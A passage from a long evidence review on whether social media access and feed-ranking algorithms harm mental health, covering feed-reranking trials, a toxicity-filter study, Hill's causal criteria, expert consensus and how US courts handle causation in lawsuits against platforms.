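| Warmth towards the other party after the study (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All the effects on warmth, anger and sadness were statistically significant. The confidence intervals for warmth nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the effect of showing fewer hostile posts), but two separate experiments with opposite treatments gave opposite results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Participants' expectations are also unlikely to explain the results, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the study moved posts without removing any.

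The two effects on warmth are about the same size, although one experiment changed exposure four times as much as the other. Perhaps a few extra hostile posts near the top of a feed matter more than many posts further down, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

The emotional effects are probably brief. Piccardi and colleagues measured anger and sadness with short questions placed in the feed. In the experiment that reduced hostility, the control group saw each question just after a hostile post, while the treatment group saw it where that post would have been. The answers are therefore close to a reaction to a single post. When participants looked back over the whole week, the groups did not differ significantly in any emotion.

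### Five alternative rankings

Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger trial, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested five alternative rankings, choosing two themselves and taking three from a competition among researchers. The trial assigned 2,729 of its 9,386 participants to the platforms' usual ranking and between 1,312 and 1,444 to each alternative. The effects below are in standard deviations (SD).

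| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Does the same and moves down toxic or outraged posts | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Swaps political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.013 |
| Swaps political posts for ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
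| Adds news from 95 reliable outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.003 |

The combined effect of the five rankings on polarization was significant, as were the individual effects of adding news and of moving toxic posts down. The trial was too small to show that these two rankings work better than the other three.

A fall of 0.027 SD is tiny. It means the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Taken alone, that 1.5-point change is significant only at the 10% level. Part of the improvement may come from people liking their own party less, since participants seem to have cooled towards it about as much as they warmed to the other.

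The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team argues in its post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings, because the change would reach phones and also affect what other people post. That is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on an index covering whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something bad for the world or had an experience that affected them negatively. Because the index combines good and bad experiences, the overall figure doesn't show which of them changed. Most of the decline came from adding news and challenging stereotypes. The team suggests that news about the other party may be "kind of a downer", or that the rankings needed more testing with users.

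The effect on daily use was small and varied by platform. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. At least on X, the existing ranking does not seem to maximize time spent.

### What the well-being result rules out

The trial measured well-being with five statements, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". The combined effect was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, which gives a 95% confidence interval of:

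−0.003 ± 1.96 × 0.019 = −0.040 to +0.034 SD

The new rankings' average effect on participants' well-being was therefore probably between a reduction of 0.04 SD and an improvement of about 0.03 SD. That range excludes a benefit as large as the 0.060 SD improvement in mood from leaving Facebook in the 2020 trials. The result is less conclusive for any single ranking, because the intervals for individual rankings extend about 0.05 SD either side of the estimate.

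The interval applies to the treatment people received, which was light. The extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites, while half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Suppose the new ranking covered a tenth of participants' scrolling and its effect was proportional to that share. A well-being gain of 0.03 SD in this trial, which the interval allows, would then imply a gain of 0.3 SD from re-ranking everything they saw.

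The results are somewhat uncertain because only 53% of the participants completed a later survey, and changes in well-being could not be measured for the rest. The completion rate was almost identical in the treatment and control groups, so a large bias is unlikely.

Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization and one to inform people; none was designed to improve mood. A ranking that cut posts about dieting or reduced late-night scrolling might do more for well-being, but this trial didn't test that.

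### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, tested an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. It used a classifier that predicts what share of readers would call a text rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.33, including some posts that most readers would have accepted.

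The researchers assigned 60% of participants to this filter, in two slightly different versions. Another 20% had posts hidden at random and 20% had nothing hidden. The filter cut toxic content from 7.8% of what people saw to almost zero.

Among participants with the filter, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD compared with the other groups (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 0.9 on a 24-point scale. The share with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points, or by 9 with the depression questionnaire's usual, slightly stricter cutoff. Twelve weeks after the start, symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher, though this estimate is less precise.

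The researchers hid random posts for one control group to test whether any disruption of the feed raises symptoms. Compared with hiding nothing, this changed symptoms by −0.08 SD, with an interval from about −0.24 to +0.08, so disruption alone is unlikely to have caused a 0.15 SD rise. But the researchers pooled both control groups, so the random group's low scores enlarge the main estimate. The filter raised symptoms by 0.20 SD compared with random hiding, which implies a rise of only about 0.12 SD compared with an untouched feed.

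Toxic posts also differ from random posts in ways other than toxicity, and may be more political, more popular or more central to a conversation. The trial shows what happened when people no longer saw the posts this classifier flagged, but the toxicity of those posts may not explain the results.

### How far to trust the result

The researchers could analyse data from 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. The rest did not complete the six-week survey or recorded no activity with the extension. People with the filter were about as likely to finish as the others, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Similar dropout rates alone do not rule out bias. If contented people left the filter group out of boredom while unhappy people left the control groups, the dropout rates could match and the filter would look harmful.

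The sample is also small for effects of this kind. With a standard error of 0.05 SD, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was at least 0.14 SD. If the true effect is smaller, a statistically significant estimate will usually be too high. The trial's estimate is two and a half times the benefit of leaving Facebook altogether in 2020, which is large for a filter that hid about 8% of the content on a desktop computer.

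The closest comparison is the ranking in Stray and colleagues' trial that moved toxic posts down. Its effect on well-being was 0.003 SD, with an interval from about −0.05 to +0.06, so it did not cause harm on the scale that the toxicity filter seems to have. Both results could be right, because moving a post down is milder than hiding it, the questionnaires differ, and participants in the toxicity trial did more of their browsing on a computer. But the difference is a good reason to repeat the toxicity trial with several thousand people before treating 0.15 SD as the size of the harm from filtering. For now, the toxicity trial is strong enough to undermine the assumption that filtering toxic posts will improve users' mental health.

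### Loneliness as the explanation

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter harmed people by cutting them off from others. Even a hostile argument shows a user what her friends care about and that other people are there. The filter raised loneliness by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect among the possible explanations they measured.

This estimate is much less certain than the one for symptoms. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through the project, so the estimate comes from 342 survey responses, two each from 171 people. Participants in the earlier wave answered the questions only at twelve weeks, when the difference was 0.07 SD and not significant. Combining the two waves gives a difference of 0.21 SD.

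Other results fit the explanation. The filter's effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances and fewer from celebrities and organizations. The effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics and often don't know each other. It was also larger among Democrats and Republicans than among independents. Toxic political posts with a clear slant usually favored the user's own party, so the filter often hid posts from the user's political allies.

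These comparisons are again subject to self-selection because participants chose for themselves whether to use Facebook or Reddit, and the researchers describe the differences between types of feed as associations. It is also unclear whether loneliness or depression came first, since participants reported both in the same survey and depression can make people feel lonely. A trial could test the explanation directly by hiding toxic posts written by strangers for one group and equally toxic posts written by friends for another.

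### Why each change needs its own test

Removing toxic posts from a platform that harms people may not reduce the harm, even if the posts are unpleasant. In an invented example, toxic posts raise a user's symptoms by 0.2 points because they upset her, but lower them by 0.3 because they keep her in touch with her friends' arguments. Flattering photos raise them by 0.5. The platform therefore raises her symptoms by 0.4 points with the toxic posts and by 0.5 without them.

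effect of leaving the platform = −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.4

effect of hiding toxic posts = −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1

Leaving the platform would make her feel better, even though filtering her feed would make her feel worse. Other posts also move up to replace the filtered ones, and if those are more flattering photos, the filter will do further harm. A deactivation trial measures the total effect of the whole platform, so its result can't be used to work out the effect of changing one part.

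Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could put warnings on toxic posts instead of hiding them, let users set their own thresholds, or moderate posts from friends more lightly. Each of these might avoid the harm, but they did not test any of them in their trial.

The researchers measured the effect on people who read toxic posts, not on the people those posts attack, so their result doesn't show that platforms should stop moderating. They also cite evidence that reducing online hate can reduce hate crimes. A filter could make its users slightly more anxious and still do more good than harm.

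### Desktop feeds, adults and text

All three trials recruited American adults who used social media on a computer. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to find their sample and accepted only those who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop or laptop. None of the trials studied teenagers who use social media mostly on their phones.

The software also evaluated posts mainly by their text. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension did not move advertisements or uncaptioned photos and videos. This matters less on X and Reddit, where much of the content is text, than it would on TikTok or Instagram, where the harm critics describe often comes from images of faces and bodies or from autoplaying videos. To re-rank those feeds, researchers would need software that can evaluate video within about a second and a way to change what a phone app displays.

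## Combining the evidence with Hill's criteria

Most of the trials that change people's feeds or pay them to leave a platform are short and involve adults, while the studies that follow teenagers for years can't exclude confounding. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with cigarettes, because nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. Hill's criteria grew out of that debate and are now often used in arguments about social media.

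### The nine considerations

Austin Bradford Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine, asked what researchers should look for once they have found a clear association that chance can't explain. He was a statistician who had helped to link smoking with lung cancer, and he took many of his examples from that work. He listed nine considerations:

1. Strength: the association is large. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers.
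2. Consistency: different researchers find it in different places and by different methods. A US government committee had found the link with smoking in 36 studies of two kinds.
3. Specificity: the exposure goes with particular diseases in particular people. Nickel refiners in South Wales died unusually often of lung and nasal cancer, but not of other causes.
4. Temporality: the exposure comes before the disease.
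5. Biological gradient: more exposure goes with more disease.
6. Plausibility: a mechanism that fits current knowledge could connect the two.
7. Coherence: a causal explanation doesn't conflict with other facts about the disease, such as its rise over time or its frequency in each sex.
8. Experiment: removing the exposure reduces the disease.
9. Analogy: a similar exposure causes a similar harm.

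Strength comes first because it limits what a hidden confounder could explain. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most twice that of non-smokers, and Bradford Hill thought it easy to imagine that diet or lack of exercise contributed to the gap. A ninefold difference is much harder to explain that way. The E-value, used earlier for the Melbourne cohort, is only 3.4 for a twofold difference but 9 + √(9 × 8) = 17.5 for a ninefold one, and researchers would probably have noticed a confounder that strong.

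People now call the list Hill's criteria, but he called its items viewpoints and refused to turn them into rules. He said that none of them proves or disproves causation and that none is indispensable. They help researchers decide whether any other explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect does.

### Triangulation

Repeating a study doesn't help if every repetition contains the same mistake. Bradford Hill gave the example of researchers who ask hospital patients about recent crises at home, comparing people with perforated ulcers to people with hernias. Someone whose marriage has just collapsed still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but can put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises every time researchers run the study, even if crises don't cause ulcers. Hill gave more weight to similar results from quite different methods.

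*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) turned this idea into a procedure. Triangulation compares results from designs whose main biases are unrelated and, ideally, push the results in opposite directions. The designs must address the same causal question. Researchers must allow for differences in the timing and length of exposure, and state each design's main biases and, where possible, their directions. A meta-analysis, by contrast, usually pools studies of one design and assumes that they are unbiased. Running several statistical models on one dataset doesn't count as triangulation, because the same measurement errors and unmeasured confounders affect them all.

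Triangulation makes a stronger case for the access effect than any one study does. Loneliness could explain why heavy users feel worse than light users, but not why groups formed at random differ after one of them leaves Facebook. Participants' expectations could explain that difference, but few students in 2004 can have expected Facebook to make them depressed. Mental health at selective colleges might have been following a different trend from that at other colleges, but this would not explain the results of the deactivation trials. If a sceptic gives each of these three explanations a 40% chance of fully accounting for its result, and the explanations are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%.

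These studies are not completely independent, because they all relied on people's own reports of how they felt. The Italian and Spanish studies used hospital records, but they measured the effect of fast internet. The designs also cover different periods, from six weeks away from a familiar platform to several semesters with a new one. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that access causes some harm than of how much harm it causes.

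We can learn little about the effect of ranking from triangulation so far. Mandile's study of Instagram's 2016 switch to a ranked feed found harm to Dutch teenagers, while the trial on X found no significant effect on adults' well-being. The studies differ in platform, participants' age and length of exposure, so neither refutes the other.

### Access and ranking compared

The table applies the nine considerations to mental health, including general well-being. The access column covers studies of hours of use and studies of joining or leaving a platform. In the ranking column, "not met" often means that nobody has done the relevant study.

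| Consideration | Designs that bear on it | Access | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Surveys, cohorts | Partly met | Not met |
| Consistency | All designs | Met for direction | Not met |
| Specificity | Surveys, college rollout | Not met | Not met |
| Temporality | Cohorts, rollouts, trials | Met | Partly met |
| Gradient | Surveys, cohorts, college rollout | Partly met | Not met |
| Plausibility | Research on mechanisms | Met | Met |
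| Coherence | Population trends, rollouts | Partly met | Partly met |
| Experiment | Deactivation and feed trials | Met for adults | Not met |
| Analogy | Research on addiction and earlier media | Partly met | Partly met |

Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, goes through the same list in *Applying The Bradford Hill Criteria To Social Media Use* and finds more support for causation. Her essay appeared in After Babel, Haidt and Rausch's newsletter. Their introduction says the essay does not definitively establish causation, since that would require examining all the relevant studies.

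On strength, her essay cites a British survey of 10,904 14-year-olds, in which girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were three times as likely to be depressed as girls who didn't use it. Haidt and Rausch compare the same heavy users with girls who spent less than an hour a day, which gives a ratio of 2.65 and an E-value of 4.7. This E-value is well above the Melbourne cohort's 1.9, but it deals only with confounding, and a single survey can't rule out reverse causation.

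The strength of an association matters less once researchers have assigned people at random. A small association in a survey is a reason to suspect confounding, but in a well-run trial it may be a real, small effect.

The trials are also fairly consistent in direction. Haidt and Rausch count 16 reduction trials with a clear measure of depression, and 14 of them found an improvement. If cutting down had no effect and each trial were equally likely to come out either way, the chance of at least 14 showing an improvement would be about 1 in 480. This assumes that researchers also published their disappointing trials.

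Lembke departs most from the lecture on specificity. She takes it to mean that no other explanation is likely, while Bradford Hill meant that an exposure is associated with particular diseases and not others. Access doesn't meet his version, because researchers have linked social media use with depression, anxiety, poor sleep, body dissatisfaction and ADHD. This isn't a serious weakness, because Bradford Hill himself pointed out that milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid, and that insisting on specificity would have kept people from blaming the dairy.

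Lembke calls the evidence for a gradient robust and cites a meta-analysis in which each extra daily hour of use was associated with a 13% higher risk of depression. But confounding can also produce a gradient, if the loneliest teenagers scroll the most. The gradient is also uneven. Norwegian teenagers who hardly used social media had more diagnoses than moderate users. Heavier users also did not benefit significantly more than lighter users from leaving Facebook or Instagram. The Melbourne cohort can't show what happens at very high levels of use, because Vijayakumar and colleagues had to group everyone above two hours a day together.

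For plausibility, she argues that social media acts on the same reward system in the brain as addictive drugs. She cites, for example, a study that scanned the brains of 169 pupils over three years and found that habitual checkers developed different responses to expected social rewards. The checking may have changed their brains, or pupils whose brains were developing differently may have checked more. Plausible mechanisms are also easy to find. A trial found that hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression, although it had seemed plausible that hiding them would improve people's mood.

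Bradford Hill believed that experiments could provide the strongest support for a causal claim. Lembke was convinced by her patients, who typically feel worse for 10 to 14 days after giving up social media and much better after four weeks. But she had no comparison group, and people tend to seek treatment when they are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. The deactivation trials are better evidence, though they found a smaller benefit and provide little evidence about teenagers. In tests of feed ranking, neither the trial on X nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a significant effect on well-being.

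The analogy with addiction rests on the craving, tolerance and withdrawal that she sees in some patients. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) instead compares social media to earlier technologies, including television and video games, that also caused alarm about children. Either analogy might be right, so analogy should count for little here.

### Seven lines of evidence

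In their chapter of the 2026 World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch organize the evidence as if for a civil trial. Three of their seven lines of evidence are testimony: what young people say, what parents, teachers and clinicians say, and what companies' internal documents contain. The other four are cross-sectional surveys, longitudinal studies, reduction trials and natural experiments.

In the testimony's survey of Americans aged 18 to 27, 47% wished TikTok had never existed, 50% wished the same of X, and 15% of YouTube. In another survey, 25% of teenage girls and 14% of boys said social media harmed their mental health. Many teenagers also reported benefits, and 52% said that what they saw made them feel more accepted or supported in hard times. Haidt and Rausch consider benefits irrelevant to safety, as they would be for alcohol. That is reasonable for judging whether many users come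 to harm, but the access effect on mental health is a net effect, so estimates of it have to include benefits.

Testimony is most useful for harms that people can observe directly, such as sexual harassment or threats to publish intimate images. A girl knows whether a stranger sent her a sexual message, but neither she, her parents, nor an employee at Meta can know how depressed she would have been without Instagram. Most of these observable harms come from contact with other users, so testimony about them is evidence about access more than about ranking.

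Haidt and Rausch call their seven lines of evidence independent, and the strength of the combined evidence depends heavily on whether they are. Suppose each line would be three times as likely to appear if social media were harmful as if it were not. Seven independent lines would then multiply the odds of harm by 3⁷, or 2,187. But teenagers, parents and clinicians have all followed the same news coverage, and cross-sectional and longitudinal studies share many confounders. If the seven lines amount to only three independent ones, they multiply the odds by 27, which is still strong evidence but much weaker than seven independent lines would provide.

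Haidt and Rausch also estimate the size of the harm, using Burnell and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which cutting down on social media improved well-being by 0.22 SD. They apply this to a questionnaire with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, on which scores below 41 suggest depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD would reduce that share to 5.0%, a fall of about a third, as they say. But an improvement of 0.06 SD, the effect on mood in the 2020 Facebook trial, would reduce it only to 6.8%, a fall of about a tenth. Both estimates use results from short trials, mostly with adults, to predict the effect on a whole population of teenagers.

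At least one of their other estimates is too high. They start with the 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 who reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, apply that rate to 39 million American social media users aged 10 to 19, and get 5.7 million. The correct product is 5.1 million, and the rate may well differ among older and younger users and on other platforms.

### Selective reading, small effects and single causes

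Haidt and Rausch say they are making the case for the prosecution, not reviewing all the research. As a result, they describe the longitudinal evidence as clear and consistent, although in the Manchester cohort a year of unusually heavy use did not predict more symptoms.

Official reviews can be selective too. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared reports by the US Surgeon General, the American Psychological Association and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The reports cited 617 different academic articles, but less than 1% of the sources overlapped. The Surgeon General favored limiting children's access, while the National Academies found that the research did not show social media causing population-level changes in adolescent health. Some of the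 mismatch in sources was inevitable because the reports ranged from 6 to 287 pages. If a short report cites 20 studies and a long one cites 400, they can share at most 5% of the combined list. Even so, with so little overlap, a policymaker's view of the science could depend heavily on which report she read.

Researchers also disagree about which results to combine. A meta-analysis of 226 studies found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad measure of well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that this average hides correlations of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression in the same analysis (0.13 and 0.12 in Lembke's essay). They are right that a broad average can't settle a question about depression. But researchers who divide the data by sex, platform and outcome can nearly always find a larger correlation somewhere, so they need to choose the subgroup and outcome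 before anyone sees the results. Depression in girls is a fair choice for newer studies, since people have worried about it for years.

Mansfield and colleagues looked at 25 widely discussed reviews and found that most of the underlying studies were cross-sectional and that their results varied greatly. In two of the meta-analyses, better studies tended to have smaller effects or more consistent results, which suggests that weak methods inflate some estimates. But the researchers selected the reviews by a score for online attention, which may not favor the most careful ones.

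They also accuse researchers of "mono-causal technological determinism", meaning blaming a complex trend on one technology and neglecting factors such as inequality or the pandemic. This is fair to anyone who treats a graph of teenage depression marked with the arrival of smartphones as proof of causation. It is less fair to Haidt and Rausch, who call social media a substantial contributor but not the only cause. Felton notes that Haidt also blames overprotective parenting and the loss of free play.

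### What a panel of experts agreed on

*A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media* (Capraro, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest attempt so far to find out what researchers agree on. More than 120 researchers considered 26 claims from Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of surveys and see revised conclusions between rounds.

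In the first survey, the experts said whether they believed each claim, whether the evidence supported it, and how good that evidence was. For causal claims, they rated the evidence on a six-level scale, from only opinion or theory to large-scale causal evidence from many field studies. A smaller team then wrote a conclusion for each claim and revised it in response to criticism. In up to three further rounds, the experts rated how accurate these conclusions were.

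| Original claim | Conclusion the panel rated | Rated accurate or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|---|
| US adolescents' mental health has declined over two decades | There is evidence of a decline | 99.2% |
| Heavy use can cause sleep deprivation | It can cause some sleep problems; how much sleep deprivation is unclear | 97.6% |
| Heavy use can fragment attention | The evidence can't confirm a causal link | 97.4% |
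| Heavy use can cause behavioural addiction | There is some preliminary correlational evidence and almost no experimental evidence | 92.2% |
| A minimum age of 16 would benefit mental health | The evidence is insufficient to support or challenge this | 93.7% |

The 93.7% in the last row agreed that the evidence on a minimum age was insufficient, not that a minimum age would work. Many experts still expected benefits that they didn't think the evidence could show. When asked for their own beliefs at the start, more than 56% expected benefits from each of three proposed policies: a minimum age, later smartphone ownership and phone-free schools. Fewer than 21% expected none.

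None of the 26 claims was directly about whether social media causes depression or anxiety, and none was about feed ranking. The panel's conclusions about sleep don't establish that social media causes either condition. All 122 experts who gave a rating agreed that chronic sleep deprivation can cause a decline in mental health, but the panel agreed only that heavy use causes "some sleep problems", which may be too mild to have that effect.

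The high agreement also came partly from the method, since the team kept rewriting conclusions until few people objected. The organizers invited several prominent sceptics who are not among the authors, and experts with more critical views were somewhat more likely to drop out. Haidt and Rausch helped draft the claims but did not analyse the data.

Each side can find support in the result. After Babel reported it under the headline *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, emphasizes that the panel found insufficient evidence for most of the claims outside a short list of agreed points. The study is a good guide to what researchers think of the evidence, but it adds no evidence about the feeds.

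### Harm to users and the rise in distress

The panel agreed almost unanimously that adolescent mental health has declined, but that agreement doesn't explain why. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that their seven lines of evidence don't prove that social media was a major cause, though they think the scale of the harm makes it likely. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026) addresses the slightly different question of whether platforms are harming whole populations now.

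Whether harm to users can explain the trend depends on how large the harm is. In an invented example, the share of teenagers with serious symptoms doubles from 6.7% to 13.4% while the share using social media rises from zero to 90%. If social media raises each user's symptoms by 0.1 SD, the share with serious symptoms rises only to about 7.9%, which accounts for less than a fifth of the increase. To explain all of it, social media would have to raise users' symptoms by about 0.4 SD.

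Felton distinguishes between one user leaving social media and everyone leaving. This weakens the argument, often made by critics, that social media can't have caused much of the rise because trials find small effects. His ideal trial would encourage whole schools of children who have never used social media to stay off it for years, and compare them with schools left alone. Nobody has run such a trial or measured how much larger the effect of mass adoption might be, so his argument answers one objection to the claim about trends but isn't evidence for it.

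International comparisons can test some rival explanations. Haidt and Rausch cite PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in which life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. A change in American schools or British health services can't explain such a widespread pattern. But these data can't separate the effects of social media from those of other things that spread at the same time, such as smartphones, online games and more open discussion of mental health. The life satisfaction figures also start in 2015, several years after the rise in distress they are supposed to help explain.

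Differences between countries would be more informative than a pattern they all share. If social media drove the trend, distress should have risen earlier and faster where teenagers adopted it earlier, after allowing for changes in diagnosis and in people's willingness to report symptoms. South Korea was the only country in the PISA comparison where life satisfaction rose significantly, even though smartphones were common among its teenagers. One exception can't refute the theory, but it shows why counting the countries where life satisfaction fell is not enough to establish it.

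The timing also doesn't fit neatly with a single turning point around 2012. Felton notes that teenage suicide in the United States began to rise around 2008, and one member of Capraro and colleagues' panel cited official US data showing that adolescent well-being and suicide rates have recently improved. Mansfield and colleagues add that the link between technology use and well-being did not grow stronger between 2005 and 2017. Social media could still have contributed, because distress could rise as more teenagers became heavy users, even if the harm per hour stayed the same.

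Trends are even less useful for judging ranking. Instagram's feed was still chronological when distress among girls began to rise in the early 2010s, so its later switch to ranking can't have started the rise. Facebook was already ranking posts by then, but its users were also getting smartphones, new apps and faster connections, and national averages can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of these other changes.

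## Standards of proof in lawsuits and existing law

A court has to decide a case even when the causal question is unsettled, while researchers can wait for a better study. In American civil lawsuits, the plaintiff usually wins if her claim is more likely true than not. Thousands of plaintiffs, including young people, parents, school districts and states, have sued social media companies over harm to minors. Some cases are in a coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles, and others are before a federal judge in Northern California.

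### General and specific causation

General causation means that a product can cause a type of injury, and specific causation means that it caused this plaintiff's injury. In *Social Media Cases* (2025), a pretrial ruling from Los Angeles County Superior Court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl assigns the two questions to different witnesses. An expert on general causation testifies about the whole population or some part of it, and doesn't have to show that the product is the only possible cause. An expert on specific causation has to know how much the plaintiff used the platforms and what else could have harmed her.

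Cohort studies and trials address general causation, and even a clear answer there can leave specific causation in doubt. If heavy use multiplies the risk of depression by RR, the share of depressed heavy users who would not have been depressed without it is:

share = (RR − 1) / RR

Even if the Melbourne cohort's risk ratio of 1.29 is entirely causal, heavy use accounts for only 22% of cases among heavy users, so it probably did not cause the symptoms of a plaintiff about whom we know nothing else. Some American courts have therefore looked for a risk ratio above 2, where the share exceeds one half. The ratio of 2.65 that Haidt and Rausch calculated for British girls would give a share of 62% if it were entirely causal.

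The formula treats depression as something a person either has or doesn't have. A feed could instead make every user's depression slightly worse, and so contribute to every case without being the main cause of any. The formula also leaves out evidence about the individual plaintiff, such as symptoms that eased whenever she stopped using an app.

Jurors can find that a defendant caused harm without calculating the defendant's share of it. Under California's standard jury instructions, they decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm and that its role was more than remote or trivial. *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) applies a similar test from Kentucky law to a school district's claims. Under that test, the conduct must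 be a material cause but need not be the sole or primary one.

This makes the confounding objection weaker in court than in a journal. A company has to persuade the jury that loneliness or something else accounts for so much of a girl's depression that the platform's part was trivial. It gains little by showing only that loneliness also contributed.

### Why ten of eleven experts could testify

Before jurors hear an expert's opinion, the judge decides whether it is reliable enough to admit. Under California precedent, judges exclude opinions that are speculative, that are based on material experts can't reasonably use, or that don't follow from the material they are based on. Judges can't choose between competing experts or settle scientific disputes. Admitting an opinion therefore means only that a qualified person could reason this way from the evidence, and the jury can still reject the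 conclusion.

In September 2025, Kuhl applied this test to eleven witnesses whom the plaintiffs had offered on general causation. She relied heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a son blamed diesel exhaust at a railway for his father's non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. One expert calculated that exposure like the father's would cause about 2,900 to 3,900 extra cancers of all kinds per million people. No study had linked diesel exhaust to this particular cancer, so the trial judge excluded the expert. An appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may combine many findings, none of which would be enough alone, and need not find a study that already states his conclusion.

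The companies preferred the *Onglyza* cases (2023), about a diabetes drug. A large trial of the drug had found no overall increase in a range of heart problems, but it did find more hospital admissions for heart failure. The researchers warned that the heart failure result could be a false positive because they had tested many outcomes. The plaintiffs' expert admitted that chance could explain it, but he still concluded from that one trial that the drug caused heart failure, and he did not consider other human studies that had found no link. The trial judge excluded his testimony, also finding faults in how he had applied six of Hill's nine criteria, and the appeals court agreed.

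Many researchers would find these two results surprising, because the excluded opinion rested on a randomized, double-blind trial and the admitted one rested on indirect evidence about a different outcome. The appeals courts were judging the experts' reasoning, so an expert's opinion could be excluded for ignoring contrary evidence even if it was based on a study with a strong design.

Kuhl found the social media experts closer to those in *Garner*, because most had reviewed many studies of several kinds. She left the weaknesses of individual studies to cross-examination. The pediatrician Dimitri Christakis, for example, cited a federal survey in which frequent social media users had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness. He acknowledged that sadness might lead to social media use, but thought it more likely that each reinforced the other. Kuhl held that this admission was no reason to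 exclude him.

Kuhl was similarly lenient about contradictions. The neuroscientist Eva Telzer planned to testify that social media causes depressed mood in teenagers, although a 2025 article she wrote with Burnell and three other academics called the association between social media use and well-being inconclusive. Twenge said that all nine of Hill's criteria were met, and testified that she had first learned about this kind of analysis from a newsletter post by Lembke, another plaintiffs' expert. The companies could raise both points at trial. Many researchers would reject Twenge's conclusion, but Kuhl had to decide only whether Twenge's method was reliable enough for a jury to hear about it.

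The companies also objected that the psychologist Gary Goldfield had combined all mental harms and all platforms in one analysis. A federal judge in New York had criticized this approach in lawsuits claiming that the painkiller acetaminophen causes autism and ADHD when taken in pregnancy. Kuhl said those lawsuits were different because they concerned two specific disorders, while the plaintiffs before her alleged a wide range of emotional harm. This is a reasonable basis for letting Goldfield testify, but jurors may apply evidence about one disorder to another. In the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, for instance, severe depression rose while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed.

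She excluded only one witness, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves. Rubaek had not systematically reviewed the research, and the plaintiffs could not identify a method connecting her clinical work to her opinion that platform features cause self-harm. Knowing what contributed to one patient's injury did not qualify her to testify about how notifications affect teenagers in general.

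Some of the ten remaining experts could testify only on limited subjects. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, could explain how features encourage excessive use but could not give an expert opinion that social media causes mental illness. According to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, Kuhl barred all the experts from discussing the companies' intent.

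### Harm from design and harm from content

Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for publishing other people's posts. Under Kuhl's rulings, a plaintiff can't hold Meta liable for carrying a harmful video on Instagram, but she can recover damages if the app's negligent design was a substantial factor in her injury. The companies argued that nobody can separate the effects of design from those of content, since an app without posts would harm no one.

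Kuhl replied that this was the wrong test. A harmful video may be a necessary part of how an injury happened without being the reason the company is liable. She compared the jury's task to that in a wrongful-firing case where the employee became depressed but was also going through a divorce. Jurors have to decide how much of the depression the employer caused, even if that is hard.

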